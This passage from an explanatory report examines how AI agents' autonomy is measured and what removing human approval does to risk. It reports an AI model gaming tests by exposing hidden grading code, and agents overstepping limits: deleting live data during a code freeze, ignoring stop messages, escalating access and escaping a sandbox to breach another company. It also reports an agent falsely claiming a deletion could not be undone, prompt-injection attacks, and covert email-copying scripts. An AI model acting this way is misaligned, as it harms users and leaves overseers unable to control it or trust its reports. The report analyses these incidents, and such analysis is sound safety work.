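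Equal steps on METR's chart also need not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten.

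By May 2026 the best agents had reached the limit of what METR's tests could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had few tasks that long, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. The people METR timed were as new to the tasks as the agent was. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project might need much less time. A horizon measured in programming also doesn't carry over to other work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer through pictures of its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models interpret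 images poorly. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

### When the agent cheats on the test

A horizon also depends on how the testers treat cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. On another, the model extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

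| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tests can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference that would take more than a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the resulting interval is so wide.

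Counting the attempts as failures makes sense for measuring what the agent does when it has to follow the rules. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR doesn't treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.

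One would expect this kind of cheating from training that rewards a model for passing a check, however it does so. METR's results don't establish that such training caused it, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

In November, METR extended its measurements to much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, in the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

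### From test tasks to a company's own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks by themselves. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

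These are large gains, but some of the change may come from the tasks rather than the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes OpenAI's own warning that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers began to give agents harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit an agent.

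In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising that figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

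Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. But even after a tenfold correction, agents' horizons would be only a quarter to a third as long as the chart suggests. His comparison also depends on extrapolation, since METR had not measured the newest models. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that an agent with a horizon of several hours can reliably do several hours of someone's actual job. If agents still fail one in five tasks that take a quarter of an hour, someone has to check their work to find the failures.

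### How long agents run before they stop

None of these figures measures how long people let agents work alone, so researchers have to measure that separately, in everyday use. A five-hour task is one that takes a person five hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an agent could finish such a task in 40 minutes. An agent could also spend an hour on a ten-minute job if it has to wait for slow software.

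Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

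The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that better models can't fully explain it, and suggests that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them.

Some of Anthropic's internal data fits this. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also compares Claude Code's 42-minute turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but this adds little support because, as Anthropic points out, the first figure measures running time and the second measures task difficulty. METR's agents also worked where mistakes harmed nobody, so a user who gives an agent less autonomy when real files are at stake may be judging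 the risk correctly.

OpenAI's researchers give their agents far more running time. According to iXBT, the agents' daily total per researcher grew from 0.5 eight-hour workdays to 5.7, or about 46 hours. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Nobody can read every step of 46 hours' work in a day, even if no single agent runs for very long. A measure based on one agent's turns, like Anthropic's, would miss this.

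### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

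Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on it. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Interruptions reflect only what users noticed, so the data don't show how much they missed. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

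The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval for an action. Claude Code learned when to ask largely through training, so nobody can look up the point at which it asks, as they could with LookOut's thresholds. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

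Anthropic also studied agents outside programming, using nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Both figures should be interpreted with some caution.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the tool calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the data. When staff checked its classifications on other material, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore an upper limit. It also includes looser involvement than a person approving the action. Humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex.

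The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, not tasks. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The piano tuners' assistant makes three tool calls for each rebooking, and one of them sends an email, so a third of its actions are irreversible and every job it completes includes one. Programming agents may read and edit files hundreds of times before they do anything that can't be undone, and software engineering makes up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, so the low average is a poor guide to how often an agent that handles mail takes irreversible actions. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some of the riskiest actions were real or part of security tests.

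All of this evidence comes from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Independent evidence is more limited. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in working use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from outside the AI laboratories, also classifies agents by how long their turns last and deliberately does not define autonomy. Its measure has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because a long turn may reflect a difficult job, a trusting user or a slow computer.

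### Loosening the permissions

Anthropic's August figures are more direct, because they show which permissions people have granted. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules were narrow, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. In practice, a rule of the second kind permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule.

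About 62% of users had at some point either switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A firm that buys an agent with step-by-step approval may therefore not have it a few months later, even if the firm never decided to give it up, because an employee tired of clicking can turn it off for all of her own sessions.

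On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The evidence it cited included an experiment on how well people review an agent's commands. Users who had already set a different default kept it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business depends on.

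## What does taking the person out of the loop change about the risk?

Switching off an agent's permission prompts doesn't change its weights, so it proposes the same actions as before, including mistakes. But each mistake now takes effect before anyone can refuse it. This creates risk in seven ways. Four can occur even when an agent follows written rules, though learning makes some of them worse: errors can accumulate, agents can act faster than people can keep up with, copies of an agent can share a fault, and it can become unclear who is responsible. The other three arise mainly from learning: agents fill gaps in vague instructions, obey text planted by strangers, and work around safeguards.

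### Errors that nobody filters

If each of a job's $N$ steps has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the whole job is right with probability $p^N$. For 100 steps at 99% reliability,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the agent gets everything right in only 37% of jobs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the figure drops below one half at 69 steps. The same formula also has an encouraging side, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the job that an agent can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to about 690.

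The formula assumes that nobody corrects an error. If the agent catches and fixes half of its errors before they matter, the effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step and the chance of success rises from 37% to 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance is 90%. A human approver who stops half of the wrong steps has the same effect as halving the agent's error rate. Without the approver, the result depends on how well the agent corrects itself.

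For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 agent runs. Agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with such a mistake, but the rate varied greatly by kind of task. Programming agents overlooked their error in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message led them to correct it. Agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Good automatic feedback can therefore do part of an approver's job. The piano tuners' assistant gets little such feedback, since no automatic test detects when a reply offends a customer.

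The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. In the programming runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Suppose an agent still gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but each wrong step gives the next a 40% chance of being wrong. The errors then cluster, and about 54% of 100-step jobs contain none. Jobs that do go wrong contain about 2.2 errors on average, compared with 1.6 if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes independent errors as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. According to the survey, runs will probably go either well or very badly, and researchers can't yet predict which.

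The error rate may not stay constant either. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares an agent to a radioactive atom, with the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord has since withdrawn that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now thinks that on tasks beyond their 50% time horizon, agents do better than the constant-rate model predicts, and on shorter tasks they do worse. The shortfall on shorter tasks matters more to a firm deciding what to leave unsupervised, because the firm will mostly choose tasks well within the agent's horizon.

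Many agents in commercial use run for far fewer than 100 steps. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If each step is 99% reliable, all ten are right about 90% of the time.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Repair helps only if there is still something to repair. Suppose a session has 500 actions, 0.8% of them are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' tool calls, and 1% of the irreversible ones are wrong. Over 10,000 sessions, the expected number of irreversible errors is

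$$500 \times 0.008 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 400$$

This averages one for every 25 sessions. The calculation doesn't require errors to be independent, because clustering them in fewer sessions wouldn't change the average. It does assume that the agent errs as often on irreversible actions as on others, and that nothing blocks a wrong action before it happens. The result also depends on the inputs. If a third of the actions were irreversible, as for an assistant that sends an email in every third tool call, the total would be nearly 17,000.

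Some evidence suggests that 400 is too low. Rahman and colleagues also looked for unsafe actions and found 65, all unnecessary for the task and three-quarters irreversible. The average run lengths imply about 78,000 steps in total, so there was roughly one irreversible unsafe action per 1,600 steps, compared with one irreversible error per 12,500 actions in the calculation above. The comparison is rough because the agents were working on benchmark tasks and language models judged which actions were unsafe.

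In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. The agent finished the build, so the benchmark scored the run as solved. If the agent had needed a person's approval for the deletion, that person could have checked what was in the directory first.

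Agents that follow written rules can also make errors that no person catches before they take effect, as Knight Capital's 4 million trades showed. But learning changes the pattern of errors. A faulty rule fails on every case that matches it until a programmer fixes it, which makes the fault easier to find once somebody looks. A learned policy may handle the same message correctly one day and wrongly the next, but it may also detect a mistake and correct it, which Knight's router could not do.

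### Actions that outrun people

An agent that waits for approval can act only as fast as a person approves its actions. If that person only observes, she has to notice a fault, work out what to do and do it before the harm occurs. Suppose the piano tuners' assistant sends 200 replies an hour and starts offering appointments on a public holiday. About 17 customers will have a wrong offer if the owner notices after five minutes, and 1,600 will if she checks only at the end of an eight-hour day.

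Knight's router followed written rules and sent orders far faster than any language-model agent works, so this mechanism doesn't require learning. Learning makes it slower for an observer to judge whether an action is right. A person can check a trading order against a limit, but to judge whether an agent should delete a file, she has to know what the agent's task is and what else uses the file. When one person runs 16 agents, even slow agents can produce work faster than she can understand it.

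Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 publicly available agents. Its researchers judged that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. A further 37% kept good records but had weak means of preventing harm, so the records would mostly help explain accidents afterwards. These are ratings of how the products work, not counts of accidents, but they suggest that a person "on the loop" would often learn of a problem too late to prevent it.

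### Gaps in the instructions

When no rule covers a situation, a rule-based agent does nothing or applies a rule meant for something else. STRIPS, the planning program of the 1970s, could choose its own sequence of steps, but only from actions that programmers had described one by one. A language-model agent will accept "sort out Thursday's bookings" and decide what that involves. Chan and colleagues compare this to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which someone delegates a task to a person with different information and incentives, without specifying how to do it.

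People leave a great deal unsaid when they delegate, because they expect others to share their sense of what is out of bounds. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which an employee would know not to do without being told. A classifier blocked both actions. These cases illustrate how agents can cross limits that nobody stated, but they don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic chose them to advertise the classifier.

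Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some program code. The agent used its administrator access to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. No rule prohibited the renaming, but a person who had to approve it would probably have asked what it had to do with finding the code.

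Approval lets the user see how the agent has interpreted a vague request before it acts. Users could write fuller instructions instead, but instructions that covered every case would be a rule list, and MYCIN's builders took a long time to write theirs. Firms use language-model agents largely because the agents can fill gaps in instructions, so some risk of misinterpretation comes with that benefit.

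### Text that redirects the agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which summarises a report by the security organisation OWASP, calls this the root cause, because there is no reliable way to mark some of the text as commands and the rest as data.

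*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the attack with the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email looks like marketing but contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys and writes a summary that looks normal. The user sees only the summary and misses the deadline.

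A customer can fool a rule-based mail assistant too, as the one who complained about handwriting did by accident. But her words can only trigger actions that somebody has already attached to a rule. A closer equivalent in conventional software is an attack in which someone types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Engineers can largely prevent that attack by passing commands and data separately, but they can't yet reliably keep the two apart inside a language model.

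The danger is greatest in an agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because one planted instruction can make the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. The AI Risk Quadrant found this combination in 98 of the 100 agents it covered. The piano tuners' assistant also has all three abilities and could hardly answer mail without them.

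Estimates of how often these attacks work vary widely. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the whole preceding conversation, which real attackers usually can't, but they had only one turn to succeed. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports much higher rates in a set of scenarios involving legal filings and confidential correspondence, from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2. A model's success rate under one set of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often a different set would succeed.

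In July 2026, a company called Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic. It ran each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published these results:

| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
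|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models, on average | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the zero success rate, because nearly every attack on the same company's models failed even without it. In Codex, Auto-review cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. In both products, fewer attacks succeeded when there was more automatic checking, but the choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of mode.

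The result also doesn't rule out a fair number of successful attacks. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the ten attempts at each scenario are much alike, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model in use. The testers also connected both products to the web through their own browser tool, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

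Willison (2026) responded that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed that his attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) first reported it as a prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed hidden instructions. Rehberger's claim therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs figures, but it shows that an agent that resists prompt injection can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

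Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, though more examples don't always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study in which training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times.

Prompt injection works on supervised agents too, because the planted text changes what the agent proposes. Requiring approval gives a person the chance to refuse, but they are more likely to refuse a proposal that looks out of place, so attackers have good reason to make the harmful action look routine. In the competition, that action always resembled what the agent was already doing, and most scenarios also required the attacker to keep any trace of it out of the final answer. The user of an unsupervised agent sees only that answer unless she reads the logs.

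### Copies that fail together

Suppose 1,000 firms each use a mail assistant that has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten firms have one each day. If all the firms use copies of one model and the same kind of message triggers the error in every copy, all 1,000 may fail on the same day, about once every 100 days. The average number of errors is the same, but the second pattern is harder to insure against, and a firm can't turn to a competitor for help if the competitor has failed too.

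Copies of ordinary software share the same faults. When Knight's staff removed the new code from seven servers, all seven began to fail in the same way as the eighth. With deep learning, a fault in one model can affect many products, because so many are now built on a few large models. Different models also share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. Their results may exaggerate the overlap, because participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for others.

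Agents that exchange messages can also pass on faults. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which hostile text in shared documents reached 60–80% of the agents across up to eight handovers. Rule-based programs can pass on bad data too, but a program designed to receive a date will normally reject a paragraph of instructions, whereas a language-model agent accepts both.

People who approve actions interrupt these patterns partly because they differ from one another. For example, one owner refuses an odd refund, another approves it, and the rest learn of the problem from the resulting complaints. A second copy of the model is a poor substitute for human reviewers because it may misread the same message in the same way.

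### Safeguards as obstacles

A safeguard that stops an agent from finishing a task lowers its training score, just as a locked file or a broken connection does. If some attempts succeed by going around the obstacle, training makes that behaviour more common. The Road Runner agent learned to exploit a gap in its Blocker in this way.

This doesn't strictly require learning. A planner like STRIPS would also search for another route if somebody removed one of its actions, but it could use only the actions on its list, whereas a language-model agent with access to a command line can try almost anything a programmer could type. A program that follows a fixed list of rules doesn't search for another route, so it remains blocked.

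Developers want agents to persist when a download fails, and most obstacles an agent meets are faults it should get around. But an agent may not be able to tell a fault from a prohibition. Anthropic's agent that turned to a public site after a failed upload was working around a fault, but it crossed a boundary that did not appear in any error message. Such cases are evidence of misplaced persistence, which is weaker than evidence that an agent recognises a safeguard and sets out to defeat it. When a person approves each step, they see every workaround as a new request. Without that approval, only another safeguard can stop a workaround, and the agent may treat that safeguard as an obstacle too.

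### Who answers for the result

Suppose the piano tuners' assistant promises a customer a refund that the firm doesn't owe. One company trained the model and another built the harness. The owner banned refunds in the instructions but never added a check to enforce the ban, and an employee turned off the permission prompts. All four contributed to the mistake, and each can blame somebody else. If the employee had approved the message, people would probably hold her responsible, though not always fairly.

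Chan and colleagues discuss a "responsibility gap", a term from Goetze (2022), between the engineers who design an autonomous system and what it eventually does. They think responsibility stays with people. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and they argue that a firm can likewise answer for its agents. They would also look beyond individuals to the commercial pressure and company culture that lead people to release a system too early.

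Knight's case supports Chan and colleagues' principle that some person or company must answer for what an agent does. Nobody approved the trades that ruined Knight, but the SEC still charged the firm, and it didn't have to decide which programmer was most at fault. The principle doesn't establish how to divide blame between a model's developer, the builder of the harness and the user, and Knight's case doesn't help with that because the firm filled all of those roles itself.

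Learning makes responsibility harder to divide because it makes the cause of a failure harder to establish. The SEC could point to a missing counter. Wang and colleagues scanned the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents and found that in 26 of them, a content filter had cut off the agent in charge. The harness then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written. In most of these cases, the people who had labelled the records for research had blamed a different agent. Those labellers had complete records and no stake in the outcome, and most courts and customers would not have both.

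### Is interaction the real source of the risk?

*The Risk Isn’t Agency. It’s Interaction*, an essay by a researcher who builds simulations of interacting agents, argues that systems become unpredictable as soon as they are connected, long before any of them sets its own goals. One system's output becomes another's input, their decisions change the conditions for later decisions, and feedback loops form. Even if no component is malicious and each one passes its tests and works as designed, the whole can do something that nobody intended, and there may be no single decision to blame. This has already happened in finance and supply chains, where the parts were much simpler. If the essay is right, a firm that checks how far each agent may act alone is checking the wrong thing.

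The essay contains no measurements, but results from an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite support it. Researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams in which agents communicated as equals still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%, because the correct information had no other path to reach them. Assessing the agents one at a time would not have revealed that difference.

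But interaction between agents can't be the main source of every risk described here. The agent that deleted the experiment and the one that tried to publish an internal report were both working alone. Interaction also becomes dangerous quickly only when the agents are autonomous. If a person had to approve each message between two agents, a feedback loop could run no faster than she could read. The essay's own advice is to begin with semi-autonomous systems under tighter human oversight, because full autonomy leaves too little room to intervene. That is hard to reconcile with its title, unless "agency" there means only the power to set one's own goals, which today's agents don't need in order to do harm. The essay is right, though, that it is a mistake to approve an agent for unsupervised work based only on solo tests if it will work among other agents.

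### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades, as fast as organisations could adapt to them. They think AI can be controlled without a model that has perfect values or a person who approves everything, because engineers already run dangerous systems by limiting what each part can reach, monitoring it, and installing fail-safes and circuit breakers. Firms have a commercial reason to avoid agents that misbehave, and regulators are strictest where mistakes can kill people. An agent would have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. On this view, removing the approver is an ordinary step in automation, and ordinary engineering and institutions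 can manage much of the risk.

Knight fits this well, because the safeguards the SEC pointed to, such as a second technician to check the installation, required no new science of AI. In the more recent AI Risk Quadrant, only 11% of agents combined a large attack surface with strong defences, and according to Help Net Security, most of those inherited their defences from company access-control and auditing systems older than the AI. Even prompt injection, which has no complete remedy inside the model, does less damage if the agent can't reach anything valuable. Willison drew much the same conclusion from the Trajectory Labs results, and wants to run agents without the data and tools that could do harm.

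The same 11% is also the main difficulty for this view, because ordinary controls protect only the firms that install them, and the agents with the greatest reach had some of the weakest defences. Eugene Neelou, the project's leader, attributes this to employees starting to use coding and computer-use agents without going through the purchasing process that would have triggered a review. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow because institutions are slow, but an employee can switch off permission checks in seconds. Knight also had a commercial motive and a regulator, but after its October 2011 accident it repaired only the part that had failed.

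Circuit breakers also work partly because electricity doesn't adapt to get around them. Controlling an agent that searches for other routes is more like computer security, which assumes an opponent who probes for gaps. Computer security is an established engineering tradition too, and Narayanan and Kapoor draw on it. But its defenders have to keep finding and closing gaps for as long as the system runs, which takes much more work than installing a circuit breaker.

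## What went wrong when agents worked unsupervised in 2025 and 2026?

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database, and in February 2026 a mail agent deleted its user's messages. Users had told both agents to wait for permission. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, although OpenAI had given them no direct access to the internet. The three incidents happened for different reasons.

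### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building a web app with an agent from Replit, whose customers make software by describing what they want. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without his permission and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change a program. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that it held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

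The freeze was only an instruction to the model, like the piano tuners' ban on refunds, so it couldn't rule out a deletion. The agent still had access to the live data, and evidently nothing outside the model enforced the freeze.

*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, reports that Replit recovered the deleted data. The agent had told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes.

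The facts come mainly from Lemkin's posts on X. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded to them, and the deletion isn't in dispute. The cause is much less certain. Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and Tom's Hardware repeated the agent's answer that it had "panicked". A language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. This agent was wrong about the rollback, and AI Incident Database's *Replit* adds that it reportedly made up test results and data, so its explanation is poor evidence of why it deleted the database.

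### The mailbox that outgrew its instructions

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to tidy her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). OpenClaw followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but after she connected her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 messages.

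Yue blamed compaction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. Her main inbox was so large that the harness had to replace the record of the job with a summary, and she thought the summary left out the rule about waiting. If she is right, the weeks of good behaviour couldn't have revealed the fault, because the test inbox was too small to cause it. Similarly, CoinRun's training levels couldn't reveal the agent's fault, because the coin was always on the right.

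Her second check, sending messages from her phone telling OpenClaw to stop, also failed. It continued until she ran to the computer and ended the program by hand. A stop message is more text for the model to process, and the model may not act on it. Ending the program stops the loop regardless of what the model would have done next.

Public accounts of the case are based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and they differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that "hundreds" of emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

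A later case suggests that compaction can cause trouble even when the summary is accurate. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, describes a report that OpenAI published on 18 November 2026 about one of its research models in training. The agent was asked to write a document about health and fitness priorities. After compaction, the summary still described that task correctly, but the agent looked for a script about vehicle expenses that nobody had mentioned. It then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring caught the case.

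OpenAI suspects that a security measure, training the model to resist prompt injection, caused the behaviour, though Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes the company as "uncertain".

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. The main remaining check was the sandbox, a closed environment with no direct route to the internet. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the breach to the sandbox's connection to an internal service that supplied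 software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks they couldn't complete, probed the package service and began leaving notes for one another on it | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team observed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service | Staff investigated a security alert, traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
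| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the routes they had used |
| 7–9 July | Agents found other routes to the internet and a new way to leave notes | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach, and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
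| 19–21 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert, stopped the tests, connected the two events and disclosed them |

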